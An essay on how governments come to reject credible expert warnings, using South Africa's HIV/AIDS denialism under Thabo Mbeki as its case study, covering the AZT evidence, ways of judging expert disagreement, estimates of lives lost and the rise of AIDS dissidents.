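# How governments come to reject credible technical warnings, and what this implies for AI

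## When has a government rejected a credible warning?

Between 1999 and 2008, the South African government questioned whether HIV causes AIDS and held back the drugs that treat the virus. An early public sign was President Thabo Mbeki's speech to the upper house of parliament on 28 October 1999, published as *Address of President Mbeki, at the National Council of Provinces* (1999). Many South Africans wanted public hospitals to supply AZT, a drug against HIV. Mbeki told members that court cases against the drug were pending in three countries, and that a "large volume of scientific literature" alleged that it was toxic enough to endanger health. He had asked the health minister to look into the matter, and he urged members to read the literature themselves on the internet.

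Mbeki acknowledged the epidemic that day and called it a catastrophe. Five weeks later, in the *Address by President Thabo Mbeki World AIDS Day* (1999), he called it a "silent killer". His doubts in late 1999 were about the remedy. He also presented himself as listening to experts, saying it would be irresponsible to ignore the "dire warnings" of medical researchers. Members of parliament therefore had two warnings to consider. Most HIV specialists warned that babies would catch the virus from their mothers unless the state supplied drugs such as AZT, while a few critics warned that AZT itself was dangerous.

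A credible technical warning is a statement by relevant experts, based on published evidence or argument, that serious harm will or may follow unless somebody acts. A government rejects such a warning when it refuses to accept the warning's factual claims. How governments come to do this matters again because researchers are now warning of serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI).

### Four ways of not acting on a warning

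The phrase "in denial", which people often use for governments that ignore experts, is too broad. In *States of Denial*, the sociologist Stanley Cohen (2001) used "denial" both for disputing the facts and for recognizing them but ignoring what follows from them, and he admitted that the word's ambiguities were "gross". For governments, it helps to separate four responses.

A government may dispute the facts, as Mbeki did over AZT. The sociologist Martin Weinel gives George W. Bush as another case in *Thabo Mbeki, HIV/AIDS and bogus scientific controversies* (2009). As US president, Bush declined to act on climate change, citing a controversy among scientists over the human role in it. But the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for governments, had endorsed the view that fossil fuels were at least partly to blame.

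A government may also accept the facts and choose a policy that the experts dislike. Weinel's example is nuclear waste. Experts agree that long exposure to high doses of its radiation kills, which rules out storing it in cardboard boxes in central Johannesburg. Ministers who accept this can still choose between building shielded stores and giving up nuclear power. British pandemic planning involved a similar choice. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024), the government's 2011 strategy relied on people following advice voluntarily and kept legal compulsion as a last resort. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, confirmed to the inquiry that this was a deliberate and longstanding decision. Critics may think it was a bad decision, but the ministers who made it accepted that pandemics happen.

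The same strategy shows how a government can accept the facts and fail to act on them. It called for flexible plans that officials could adapt to an outbreak of another disease such as SARS, but officials made pandemic-scale plans only for influenza. The health service already used testing, contact tracing and isolation against rare and dangerous infections, but nobody prepared to use them on a national scale. The first recommendation in Deirdre Hine's review of the response to the 2009 influenza pandemic was that ministers should decide early how to keep their response in proportion to the risk. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the strategy did not adequately consider this. The Inquiry also received no adequate explanation for the gap between planning for influenza and planning for other new diseases.

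Finally, a government may believe a warning and want to act on it, but lack the means. Until 1998, the only AZT treatment proven to protect babies from HIV required months of pills for the mother, an intravenous drip during labour and six weeks of syrup for the child. Treatment Action Group, a US organisation of AIDS campaigners, put the cost at about $800 per patient in *CDC/Thai Vertical Transmission Results Silence Critics*. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in *Short-Course Regimen of AZT Proven Effective in Reducing Perinatal HIV Transmission* (1998), described the treatment as essentially out of reach for the countries where more than 90 percent of HIV infections occurred. A poor country's health ministry that supplied no AZT in 1996 may therefore have believed the warning but been unable to afford the treatment.

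What follows is mainly about governments that dispute the facts. The other three responses matter mostly because governments mix them and can use one to hide another. The British newspaper The Independent reported that South Africa's government justified its opposition to antiretroviral drugs by their cost, their toxicity and the lack of infrastructure to deliver them. In citing toxicity, the government was disputing the facts. In citing infrastructure, it was saying that it was unable to act. Citing cost could mean either that it couldn't afford the drugs or that it chose to spend the money elsewhere. One way to find out which reason mattered most is to see what a government does when an obstacle disappears.

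### What doctors knew about HIV and AZT by 1999

HIV infects immune cells and gradually weakens the body's defences. AIDS is the most advanced stage of the infection, when a person develops one or more of about twenty serious infections and cancers that take advantage of the damage. Antiretroviral drugs (ARVs), such as AZT (also called zidovudine), stop the virus from multiplying. Immune cells then live longer, and having less virus in the body makes a person much less likely to infect others, according to the World Health Organization's *HIV* (2026). Without treatment, a mother can pass HIV to her baby during pregnancy, at birth or through breast milk. In 1998, about 500,000 infants a year caught the virus around birth, most of them in developing countries, according to CDC's *Administration of Zidovudine During Late Pregnancy and Delivery*.

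The evidence that AZT could prevent this came from ACTG 076, a trial run by the Pediatric AIDS Clinical Trials Group and reported in *Reduction of maternal-infant transmission of human immunodeficiency virus type 1 with zidovudine* (1994). From April 1991, the investigators randomly assigned 477 pregnant women with HIV to AZT or a placebo, without the women or their doctors knowing which. At the first analysis, they knew the HIV status of 363 babies. Thirteen of the 180 in the AZT group had the virus, against 40 of the 183 in the placebo group. After adjusting for babies they had not yet followed for the full period, the investigators estimated the risk of infection by 18 months at 8.3 percent with AZT and 25.5 percent with the placebo, a relative reduction of 67.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 41 to 82 percent). Treating six mothers prevented roughly one infection.

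The difference was large enough that an independent monitoring board recommended closing the trial to new patients and offering AZT to the women in the placebo group who had not yet given birth. Short-term side effects were small. Babies who received AZT had lower haemoglobin at birth, but by twelve weeks the two groups were alike. CDC's 1994 report *Zidovudine for the Prevention of HIV Transmission from Mother to Infant* acknowledged several gaps in the evidence. The trial had excluded women whose immune systems the virus had already badly damaged, it could not show which of the three stages of treatment prevented infection, and nobody yet knew the long-term effects on mothers or children. So it was legitimate to ask whether AZT was safe. American doctors asked too, and arranged to follow the families for years. In August 1994 a US government task force still issued recommendations for using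 the drug in pregnancy, as later CDC guidelines record.

Two later trials addressed the objection that the treatment was impractical. In February 1998 Thailand's health ministry and the CDC announced that a short course of AZT pills late in pregnancy and during delivery, with no drip and no dose for the baby, cut transmission by half. In September 1999 Guay, Musoke and colleagues reported in *Intrapartum and neonatal single-dose nevirapine compared with zidovudine* on 626 women at a hospital in Kampala, Uganda. Half received one tablet of another ARV, nevirapine, when labour began, and their babies received one dose within three days. The other half received a short course of AZT. By 14 to 16 weeks, 13.1 percent of the babies in the nevirapine group had HIV, compared with 25.1 percent in the AZT group, although nearly all the mothers breastfed. Mbeki gave his speech weeks after this paper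 appeared. Weinel judges that by then it was practically certain that the benefits of ARVs in preventing mother-to-child transmission largely outweighed the risks.

### How a non-expert can tell

Mbeki advised parliament to read the literature, and he did so himself. He later recalled working through papers with dictionaries around him and phoning the health minister to ask what a word meant. Weinel credits the effort but rejects the method. He argues that a lay reader can often follow what a paper claims but cannot tell how much weight it carries, because scientists decide which results to believe largely in person, at conferences and workshops, and by knowing the reputation of a laboratory or a co-author.

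If reading is not enough, a president or a voter needs some other way to choose between experts who disagree. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five sources of evidence: the arguments each side offers, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Arguments help least, because a novice can seldom check the technical premises or judge how strongly they support the conclusion. A novice can sometimes see that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. That is some evidence that the first expert knows more, though a skilled debater can create the same impression. A collection of papers on the internet offers little of this evidence, since a reader may see an accusation and never find the reply.

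Agreement looks like stronger evidence, and Goldman uses probability theory to show when it is. Suppose an expert would believe a claim in 80 percent of cases where it is true and in 20 percent of cases where it is false. Hearing that she believes it should multiply the odds in its favour by 80/20, or 4, so that someone who began at even odds now thinks it 80 percent likely. A second expert adds a further factor:

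P(second believes | first believes, claim true) ÷ P(second believes | first believes, claim false)

If the second expert is equally good and judges independently, this factor is also 4, and the probability rises to about 94 percent. If he repeats whatever the first expert thinks, he is as likely to agree when she is wrong as when she is right. The factor is then 1, and the probability stays at 80 percent however many such followers there are. The *Mail & Guardian*, a South African newspaper, criticised Mbeki and pointed out that statutory bodies in more than 100 countries had found that the benefits of ARVs outweighed the risk. Their agreement is substantial evidence, because reviewing drugs critically is a regulator's job. It is weaker evidence than 100 independent findings, because the regulators would have drawn on many of the same trials.

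Goldman uses "third-party appraisal" to mean credentials and the ratings that other experts give. South Africa had an official body for such appraisal, the Medicines Control Council, which had approved AZT, according to the manufacturer. The health minister rejected two of the council's reports on ARVs.

To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38 percent of the papers with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A South African minister therefore had reason to discount Glaxo Wellcome, which made AZT and told the *Mail & Guardian* that Mbeki was "misinformed". But public research agencies in the United States and France had started ACTG 076, and the Thai government had conducted the short-course trial, so the case for AZT did not depend on the company's word. A bias shared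 by a whole discipline is harder to detect. Goldman notes that researchers who compete for funds may habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders, and an outsider who consults more members of the same discipline will hear the same overstatement.

Goldman thinks track record may be the best guide of the five. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone can see whether the prediction was right. Medicine allows a similar check. Researchers said in 1994 that AZT would protect babies, and by 1998 blood tests on babies in Thailand could confirm it. This check requires results, so it helps little with a warning about something that has never happened.

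Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed", and other philosophers doubt that novices can apply his tests reliably without some of the expertise they lack. But a novice did not need much subtlety to judge AZT in 1999. Expert agreement, official appraisal and track record all favoured the drug, even without counting the manufacturer, whose interest was the most suspect.

### Why a credible warning may still be wrong

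A warning's credibility depends on the evidence an outsider has for trusting it at a given time, and that evidence can mislead. Experts who agree may all have relied on the same faulty source. Researchers in a discipline may share a bias, or the discipline may have earned its good record on easier questions. Weinel says climate scientists "might be wrong", but argues that politicians should take their conclusions into account because no better advice is available.

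A warning can also be right in general but wrong in its details. British officials correctly expected a pandemic but assumed that a response suited to influenza would also work against another respiratory virus. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that influenza had "proved an imperfect model for Covid-19".

Doubting an official figure is not always a mistake. Minutes before he raised AZT, Mbeki attacked a police estimate that only one rape in 36 came to the authorities' attention. He said the police could not explain where the number came from. If so, he was right to distrust it. He introduced his remarks on HIV with the word "similarly", but AZT, unlike the police estimate, had randomised trials supporting it. Whether a government is wrong to reject a warning depends on how good the warning was, which has to be judged case by case.

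### Three mechanisms

Dissident experts, political identity and cost avoidance help explain how a government can reject a warning as well supported as the one about HIV. Dissident experts are credentialed people who dispute the main view of their field, rightly or wrongly. Their existence lets a government treat a question as open even when the controversy is what *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts* (Weinel, 2008) calls "counterfeit", meaning that it looks scientific to outsiders but is not actively disputed among the relevant experts. Political identity, or loyalty to a group, party or nation, can make a factual claim feel as if it came from a friend or an enemy. Cost avoidance is the habit of doubting or playing down a warning because acting on it would be expensive.

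The mechanisms can act together. The Independent reported that while the national government was citing the cost and toxicity of ARVs, the African National Congress in the Western Cape, part of the national governing party, accused the white-led Democratic Alliance, which ran the province, of trying to poison black people with the drugs. The idea that ARVs were poison had come from dissidents, and the party used it against a political rival. A government that believed the drugs were poison also had no reason to pay for them.

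## What did South Africa's government do about HIV, and how many lives did it cost?

Mbeki's quarrel with medical scientists began almost three years before his speech on AZT, over a drug that he wanted patients to have.

### Virodene and the medicines regulator

In January 1997, Mbeki was deputy president under Nelson Mandela. Two researchers at the University of Pretoria, Olga and Ziggie Visser, told the health minister, Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, that they had a promising AIDS treatment, which they called Virodene. Its active ingredient was dimethylformamide, a toxic industrial solvent. The Vissers had already given it to eleven patients without the legally required permission, and they complained that, to protect drug companies' profits, an "AIDS Establishment" was blocking their work. Dlamini-Zuma invited them to bring some of the patients to a cabinet meeting, where ministers gave them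 a standing ovation and agreed to help the Vissers win approval for a scientific trial. The economist Nicoli Nattrass (2006), in *AIDS, Science and Governance*, quotes the cabinet secretary, Jakes Gerwel, who likened the meeting to a church confessional and remembered above all "the pride in South African scientists".

The Medicines Control Council's committees of independent scientists, mostly from universities, decided which trials could go ahead. They refused the Vissers' first application and the later ones. Mbeki accused the council of denying AIDS patients the "possibility of mercy treatment". Dlamini-Zuma appealed to the party loyalty of its chair, the pharmacologist Peter Folb: "You're ANC. Why won't you back me on this?"

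She then set up a team to review the council, and the team recommended abolishing it. She also suspended the registrar of medicines and his deputy, though arbitrators later overturned the suspensions. Folb lost his post in 1998. Nattrass writes that his term expired that April and the minister replaced him. Geffen and Cameron (2009), in *The deadly hand of denial*, say he was dismissed as chair and then pressured to resign from the council altogether. Geffen and Cameron were not neutral, since Nathan Geffen was treasurer of the Treatment Action Campaign (TAC), the patients' movement that fought the government over ARVs, and Edwin Cameron was a Constitutional Court judge who had spoken publicly about living with HIV. In both accounts, though, Folb lost his post soon after he refused Virodene.

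His successor was Helen Rees, who has worked on HIV in South Africa for four decades (Malan 2026, *Helen Rees*). Observers expected her to be more sympathetic to the minister, but under her the council kept refusing the Vissers permission for trials. The Vissers eventually tested Virodene on Tanzanian soldiers, with support from the ANC. According to Geffen and Cameron, there was conclusive evidence by 2002 that Virodene was unfit for people to take.

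In 1997 Mbeki rejected the regulator's judgement about a single drug, but nobody in this affair doubted that HIV causes AIDS. Olga Visser told the cabinet that her drug "destroyed" the virus, which would not have helped patients if HIV were harmless.

### From doubting a drug to doubting the virus

On 9 October 1998, speaking on Mandela's behalf, Mbeki launched a national Partnership Against AIDS. He told South Africans that HIV was real and that 1,500 of them caught it every day. That same year, Dlamini-Zuma shelved plans for pilot sites to give AZT to pregnant women with HIV in public hospitals. Affordability was among her reasons (Nattrass 2005, *AIDS Policy in Post-Apartheid South Africa*). The TAC held its first protest on 10 December 1998, when a small group fasted for a day at a Cape Town cathedral and called for free AZT for pregnant women.

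Mbeki became president in June 1999, with Manto Tshabalala-Msimang as his health minister. Nattrass believes that by then he had immersed himself in the dissidents' writings and was in close contact with several of them. That October he gave a speech on the dangers of AZT. In February 2000 Tshabalala-Msimang revealed that she had turned down the Medicines Control Council's two favourable reports on the drug because she wanted more information about toxicity.

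Soon Mbeki was questioning not only AZT but also whether HIV caused AIDS. On 3 April 2000 he wrote to world leaders, including Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, defending the dissidents and comparing them to heretics who would once have been burned at the stake. While objections to AZT concerned only one drug, *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues, 2008) notes that doubt about the cause of AIDS extended to every ARV, because all of them target HIV.

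In May 2000 Mbeki convened a Presidential AIDS Advisory Panel of about 33 members. One of its stated aims was to determine whether HIV causes AIDS. About half the members were dissidents, whereas a panel that reflected opinion in the field would have had perhaps one or none. The best-known dissident was Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California. The other members included Luc Montagnier, one of the discoverers of HIV, and Malegapuru Makgoba, the immunologist who headed South Africa's Medical Research Council.

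The panel met in May and July 2000 and reported in March 2001 without agreeing on anything important. The mainstream scientists presented evidence that babies with HIV quickly developed AIDS and that ARVs greatly reduced mother-to-child transmission. The dissidents replied that AIDS would disappear at once if governments outlawed HIV testing and stopped using ARVs. Nattrass thinks nobody will ever know whether Mbeki sincerely expected agreement or wanted to delay a decision. Either way, he and his minister could describe the science as contested and ask for more research before supplying the drugs.

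Scientists elsewhere answered with the Durban Declaration, which the journal *Nature* published in July 2000, days before an international AIDS conference in Durban. Its 5,000 signatories stated that HIV causes AIDS and predicted that denying the evidence would cost countless lives. Mbeki's spokesman, Parks Mankahlana, had warned that a copy sent to the president would end up in the office dustbins. Mbeki opened the conference with a speech about poverty as a cause of ill health, and hundreds of delegates walked out.

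By then the controversy was hurting him at home, including among the trade unions allied with his party. In September 2000 he told parliament that the government's programme was based on the thesis that HIV causes AIDS, although he personally thought the virus could be at most one contributing factor. In mid-October he announced he was withdrawing from the public debate.

He did not withdraw completely. In a television interview in April 2001, he avoided a question about taking an HIV test, saying that it would be "confirming a particular paradigm". That September he used 1995 figures he had found on the internet to suggest that AIDS accounted for only 2.2 percent of recorded deaths and that the government should reconsider its health spending. But the Medical Research Council had just finished a study that found a steep rise in death rates, especially among young people, which matched models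 of the epidemic. The government was withholding the study, but somebody leaked it to the press in October. The health department said the figures were estimates and not definitive. Makgoba came under pressure to withdraw the study and refused.

### Nevirapine and the treatment plan

In 2000 Boehringer Ingelheim offered South Africa its drug nevirapine free for five years. Mother and baby needed only one dose each, which made it the simplest ARV programme a health service could run. The government confined the drug to a few pilot sites until 5 July 2002, when the Constitutional Court ordered ministers to let doctors use it wherever they judged it medically necessary. Even then coverage grew slowly. Chigwedere and colleagues estimate that under 3 percent of women with HIV received the drug before 2003, and no more than 30 percent in 2005. In 2002 the government also obstructed a $72 million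 grant that the Global Fund, an international body that finances HIV programmes, had awarded to KwaZulu-Natal province.

These measures concerned babies and prevention, and treatment for adults came later. Until 2003, public hospitals generally treated the infections that AIDS brings but not the virus itself. After street protests and a revolt in the cabinet, the government published a national treatment plan on 19 November 2003. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* (Gow, 2009) reports that the plan's targets were 53,000 patients on ARVs in the first financial year and just over a million by 2007/08, at a total cost of about 12 billion rand, with 22,500 new health workers. The health department then said it could not begin until it had completed its tender for the drugs. The TAC threatened to sue, and with a general election approaching, the department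 agreed to buy an interim supply. Treatment began in earnest in March 2004.

The programme missed its targets by a wide margin. The World Health Organization and UNAIDS, the United Nations AIDS programme, estimated that 206,500 people were on ARVs in December 2005, or 21 percent of those who needed them. The drugs' main supplier estimated about 350,000 for February 2008. Gow distrusts these estimates and the health department's higher ones because the government kept poor records. He attributes the shortfall to weak political commitment and a health system that could not hire enough staff. The government spent only $1.6 billion of the $1.9 billion it had planned over five years, mainly because provinces could not make the necessary changes in time.

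Meanwhile, Tshabalala-Msimang promoted alternatives to the drugs her own department was distributing. She recommended garlic, lemon and beetroot, and supported Matthias Rath, a vitamin salesman who claimed that multivitamins treated AIDS. At the 2006 international AIDS conference in Toronto, the South African stand prominently displayed lemons and garlic. When she fell ill later that year, her deputy, Nozizwe Madlala-Routledge, and the deputy president, Phumzile Mlambo-Ngcuka, worked with the TAC on a new national plan that activists praised. Tshabalala-Msimang returned in 2007, and that August Mbeki dismissed Madlala-Routledge. Lasting change came after the ANC forced Mbeki out of office. On 25 September 2008, his first day as president, Kgalema Motlanthe replaced Tshabalala-Msimang with Barbara Hogan, who declared the era of denialism over.

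### How researchers counted the deaths

Researchers have to estimate how many people died because the government delayed treatment, since death certificates don't record this. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a different policy, and the result depends heavily on which alternative policy they choose.

Chigwedere and colleagues, at the Harvard School of Public Health, asked how many people South Africa could reasonably have treated between 2000 and 2005. They considered the falling price of the drugs, the growth of international funding and the record of two neighbours, Botswana and Namibia, which had epidemics of similar scale and similar resources per person. By 2005 Botswana was treating 85 percent of those who needed ARVs and Namibia 71 percent. For South Africa they assumed much less, with coverage of 5 percent in 2000 rising to 50 percent in 2005. They used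 the number of people who died of AIDS each year, as UNAIDS estimated it, to represent those who needed treatment. Their sum for each year is:

lives lost = AIDS deaths × (feasible coverage − actual coverage)

| Year | AIDS deaths | Actual coverage | Feasible coverage | Gap (percentage points) | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | 3% | 5% | 2 | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | 3% | 10% | 7 | 18,900 |
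| 2002 | 290,000 | 3% | 20% | 17 | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 27 | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | 10% | 40% | 30 | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 27 | 86,400 |
| Total | | | | | 334,300 |

Actual coverage was below 3 percent until 2003 and below 10 percent in 2004, so the percentages in the table slightly favour the government.

ARVs do not cure HIV, so a "life lost" here means a death that treatment would have postponed. The calculation uses an average delay of 6.7 years, the estimate for African patients who start treatment late and receive only the cheapest combination of drugs. Starting earlier would have given 9.8 years. Multiplying 334,300 lives lost by 6.7 years gives about 2.2 million years of life.

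For babies the calculation has one more step, because nevirapine protects only some of them. The authors assumed that 60,000 babies a year caught HIV from their mothers. They took the lower of two official estimates, 68,000, and reduced it further, although the health department's own figure was 105,000. They assumed that the government could have reached 5 percent of mothers in 2000 and 55 percent in 2005. Nevirapine, they assumed, would have prevented 47 percent of the infections among the babies it reached. In 2004, when feasible coverage was 45 percent and actual coverage 10 percent, the sum is:

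60,000 × 0.35 × 0.47 = 9,870 babies

Over the six years, the total is 35,532 infections. Each meant 45 lost years of life, assuming a life expectancy of 48 and an average survival of three years for an untreated baby with HIV. That makes 1.6 million years lost, or 3.8 million including the loss among patients with AIDS.

The 47 percent comes from the Kampala trial, which compared nevirapine with a short course of AZT. Most South African mothers received no treatment. If AZT prevented any infections in the trial, nevirapine's benefit over no treatment was greater than 47 percent, and the estimate for babies is too low.

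Some commentators add the 35,000 infected babies to the 330,000 lives lost and give a total of 365,000 deaths. That sum may count some children twice, since the UNAIDS death figures cover children as well as adults.

### Which assumptions matter most

The estimated number of lives lost depends most on the assumption about feasible coverage. If coverage could have peaked at only 40 percent instead of 50, the estimate would fall from 334,300 to 226,800. If it could have reached 70 percent, roughly Namibia's level, the estimate would rise to 503,300. A modest change in the assumption has a large effect because the estimate is based only on the gap between feasible and actual coverage, and actual coverage stays the same. In 2005, for example, lowering feasible coverage from 50 to 40 percent shrinks the gap from 27 points to 17, a cut of more than a third.

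The starting date matters just as much, though the study did not test it. Suppose South Africa had followed the same path two years late, with 5 percent coverage in 2002 and 30 percent in 2005. The same arithmetic then gives about 80,000 lives instead of 334,000. A defender of the government could argue that 2002 was the realistic date, because the drugs were still expensive in 2000 and the Global Fund did not yet exist. But even with a 2002 start, coverage need not have grown so slowly. Botswana launched its national programme in December 2001 and reached 85 percent by 2005. South Africa, under a minister who disliked the drugs, went from under 10 percent in 2004 to 23 percent in 2005, a faster rise than the ten points a year assumed in the study. So 50 percent by 2005 looks attainable even from a later start.

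Botswana is an imperfect comparison because its population is a small fraction of South Africa's, and a small country needs fewer clinics and doctors. It also made a greater effort. According to Gow, Botswana devoted 2.07 percent of its national income to HIV in 2005, while South Africa's government spent 0.13 percent. *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends* (Johnson, May and colleagues, 2017) found that until 2005 most South African adults who died of HIV had never been diagnosed. A faster treatment programme would have needed a much larger testing programme first.

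The number of AIDS deaths is the other weak point. UNAIDS derived it mainly from surveys of how many people had the virus. Johnson and colleagues also fitted their model to death registrations, which cover about 94 percent of adult deaths in South Africa, and estimated fewer deaths. They estimated that adult deaths from HIV peaked at 231,000 in 2006, whereas Chigwedere and colleagues used 320,000 for 2005. The gaps in the table add up to 110 percentage points, so if no year had more than 231,000 deaths, the total could not exceed about 254,000 adults. Chigwedere and colleagues got a similar figure, 240,000, from the low end of the UNAIDS range.

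Another simplification has the opposite effect and lowers the estimate. It counts only people who died in a given year, which leaves out those who needed treatment but survived into the next. Including everyone who could have been treated, more than a million people, would have raised the estimated loss to 7.9 million years of life. The estimate also excludes the infections that treating adults prevents.

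### Two more estimates

Nattrass (2008), *AIDS and the scientific governance of medicine in post-apartheid South Africa*, reached a similar figure by comparing the country with the Western Cape, a province that defied national policy and supplied ARVs earlier. She estimates that if the whole country had used the drugs at the same rate, it could have prevented about 343,000 deaths and 171,000 infections between 1999 and 2007. She used the Actuarial Society of South Africa's demographic model, which simulates how the population changes as people are born, catch HIV and die. In her scenario, hospitals start protecting babies from HIV in 1998, and the share of patients on treatment rises from 10 percent in 2000 to 65 percent in 2007.

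Geffen writes in *Lost benefit of ARVs in South Africa* that the two teams did not know of each other's work, and argues that this makes their agreement more convincing. It does rule out copying, but the agreement is partly due to similar assumptions. A steady climb from 10 percent in 2000 to 65 percent in 2007 passes through about 49 percent in 2005, almost exactly the Harvard team's figure. The totals also cover different periods. Nattrass's 343,000 deaths over nine years average about 38,000 a year, while the Harvard team's 334,300 over six years average about 56,000. Nattrass's rate is probably lower in part because a simulation follows patients over time and counts those who die despite treatment, whereas the Harvard team counted every additional patient as a life saved. Together, the studies support an estimate in the hundreds of thousands better than they support any exact number.

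Johnson and colleagues modelled a different scenario, in which South Africa followed World Health Organization guidelines promptly from 2004 onwards. They estimate that treatment prevented 1.72 million adult deaths between 2000 and 2014, and that prompt action would have prevented 2.20 million, or 480,000 more. This figure cannot simply replace the earlier ones, because it includes delays after Mbeki left office and excludes the years before 2004, when his government was refusing treatment outright. But their model, which was fitted to recorded deaths, shows that delays in supplying ARVs caused deaths on the scale that the earlier studies suggested.

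Registered infant deaths provide a check that doesn't depend on assumptions about what a different policy would have achieved. Between 1997 and 2007, eight of the nine provinces had a peak in infant deaths at two to three months of age, when many babies with untreated HIV die. The Western Cape's early use of ARVs may explain why it had no such peak, although provinces also differ in wealth, health services and how common HIV is.

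All of the estimates leave out some of the harm that the rejection of AIDS science may have caused. Geffen mentions deaths among people who took quack remedies instead of ARVs, and infections among people whom the government's mixed messages had confused about how HIV spreads. Nobody has a reliable way to count these deaths or infections.

### What Mbeki's defenders say

The most radical objection is that the deaths did not happen. In 2009 Duesberg and other dissidents published a reply to the Harvard study in the journal *Medical Hypotheses*. They argued that official statistics showed far fewer AIDS deaths and that there was still no proof that HIV causes AIDS. The journal, which did not use peer review, retracted the article within months. South African death certificates seldom name HIV, but recorded adult deaths rose rapidly until 2006 and then fell as treatment spread. Johnson and colleagues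 estimate that in 2005–06 HIV caused up to 81 percent of deaths among women aged 25 to 29. If ARVs caused AIDS, as the dissidents had claimed, deaths should have risen as hundreds of thousands of people began taking them.

In 2005 the political scientist Anthony Butler offered a more serious defence, arguing that the government was cautious because it had calculated that a treatment programme would be unfair and unsustainable. If he is right, the government could realistically have run only a smaller programme, and its policy caused fewer deaths than estimated. Geffen and Cameron reply that nobody has produced evidence that the government made such a calculation. Butler's argument also does little to explain the government's handling of nevirapine, which was free and needed no lifelong supply.

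Mbeki's spokesman offered a third defence in November 2008. He declined to discuss the former president's thinking and said the cabinet had made policy collectively. The cabinet did share responsibility, since it could overrule the health minister and did so in 2003. But Mbeki created the panel, chose the minister and kept her in office until he left.

In *The tragic cost of being unscientific* (Project Syndicate), the philosopher Peter Singer accepts that Mbeki meant no harm and appears to have believed sincerely that ARVs were toxic. He criticizes Mbeki for holding on to a minority view without letting experts test it in fair and open debate, not for having first entertained it. Mbeki did convene a panel to debate the science, but half its members held views that researchers had already examined and rejected, and he did not change his mind when the others presented their evidence.

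Mbeki has never said that he was wrong. In 2007 he told his biographer, Mark Gevisser, that he regretted withdrawing from the debate in 2000, which he had done only because his cabinet pressed him to. He returned to the subject in an open letter on 7 March 2016. The Treatment Action Campaign's *Mbeki shows no remorse for role in AIDS deaths* describes the letter as one of a series meant to improve the reputation of his presidency. *Mbeki still believes his own AIDS propaganda*, from the South African health news service Health-e News, concludes that he had not changed his position. The letter, which also appeared as Mbeki's *Brief commentary on HIV and Aids*, includes a long passage from a booklet that he and others wrote in 2002. The passage stresses two findings published in 1985, that HIV in South Africa was confined to gay men and that it was not endemic in the region. Both findings are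 compatible with the later epidemic, because a survey taken when a virus has only just arrived will find few infections. According to Gow, less than 1 percent of South Africans had HIV before 1990. By 2008 UNAIDS put the figure for adults under 50 at 18.1 percent.

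## How did a few dissident scientists come to outweigh the consensus?

The movement that persuaded Mbeki began in California, twelve years before his speech on AZT, with a scientist who had excellent credentials.

### Duesberg's argument and the answer to it

Peter Duesberg was a professor at Berkeley, a member of the US National Academy of Sciences and an authority on retroviruses, the family to which HIV belongs. In 1987 he published an article concluding that HIV could not cause AIDS by itself, and that there was no good evidence it was necessary for the disease. Smith (2024) notes in *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* that historians of HIV denial often start with this article. Duesberg later argued that AIDS was caused by toxic drugs that destroy the immune system, including AZT, which was used to treat the disease.

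Duesberg's argument relied on a real gap in knowledge, since researchers could not yet explain exactly how HIV did its damage. In 1994 Jon Cohen, a journalist at *Science*, spent three months interviewing Duesberg's supporters and critics. He reported that most AIDS researchers thought Duesberg was using uncertainty about how HIV caused AIDS to dismiss the large body of evidence that it did.

Part of the dispute concerned Koch's postulates, the traditional rules for proving that a germ causes a disease. Researchers must find the germ in people who have the disease, isolate and grow it, and show that it causes the disease in a new host. Karetnikov (2015), in *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis*, explains how HIV meets all three. Tests can detect the virus in every AIDS patient, and laboratories have grown it from patients at every stage of infection. Researchers could not deliberately infect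 people to test the third postulate, but several laboratory workers accidentally caught HIV from purified virus and developed AIDS-like symptoms. DNA sequencing matched the virus in their blood to the one they had been handling. The evidence also counts against Duesberg's theory that drugs cause AIDS. If he were right, drug users without HIV should develop it too, but the loss of immune cells typical of AIDS is extremely rare in people without the virus.

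After a while, most scientists ignored Duesberg's publications because they regarded the question as closed. A newcomer who found his articles and no recent replies could easily conclude that nobody had an answer.

Mbeki concluded that the scientists had never allowed a debate. In his letter to world leaders in April 2000, he complained that they wanted to freeze the discussion where it had stood "in the West in 1984". Weinel's doctoral thesis, *Technological Decision-Making Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2010), shows that scientists did debate the cause of AIDS after that date. Duesberg made his first challenge in 1987, and *Science* published his views in 1988. A scientist whom Weinel interviewed was then a student at an American university where Duesberg spoke that year, and one of the scientist's classes had to answer whether HIV causes AIDS.

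By 1991 Duesberg had joined other molecular biologists, along with lawyers and journalists, in the Group for the Scientific Reappraisal of the HIV/AIDS Hypothesis. A second dissident group, the Perth Group in Australia, claimed that HIV does not exist and publicly dissociated itself from Duesberg's group, but both groups opposed AZT. The website virusmyth.com made dissident writings available to anyone with an internet connection.

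### How the claims reached Mbeki

In early 1999, *The Citizen*, a South African newspaper, printed an argument between Anthony Brink, a lawyer who called himself a self-taught expert on AZT, and Desmond Martin, the president of the Southern African HIV/AIDS Clinicians Society. Brink wrote that AZT was too toxic even to be considered as a drug. Martin called it "a medicine from heaven", acknowledging its side effects but arguing that protecting babies was worth the risk. Mbeki later told a journalist that this exchange had alerted him to the dispute and that Brink had sent it to him. James Myburgh, a South African editor who investigated the affair, thinks it came through Ziggie Visser, one of the promoters of Virodene. Mbeki probably read it in late April or early May 1999, weeks before he became president.

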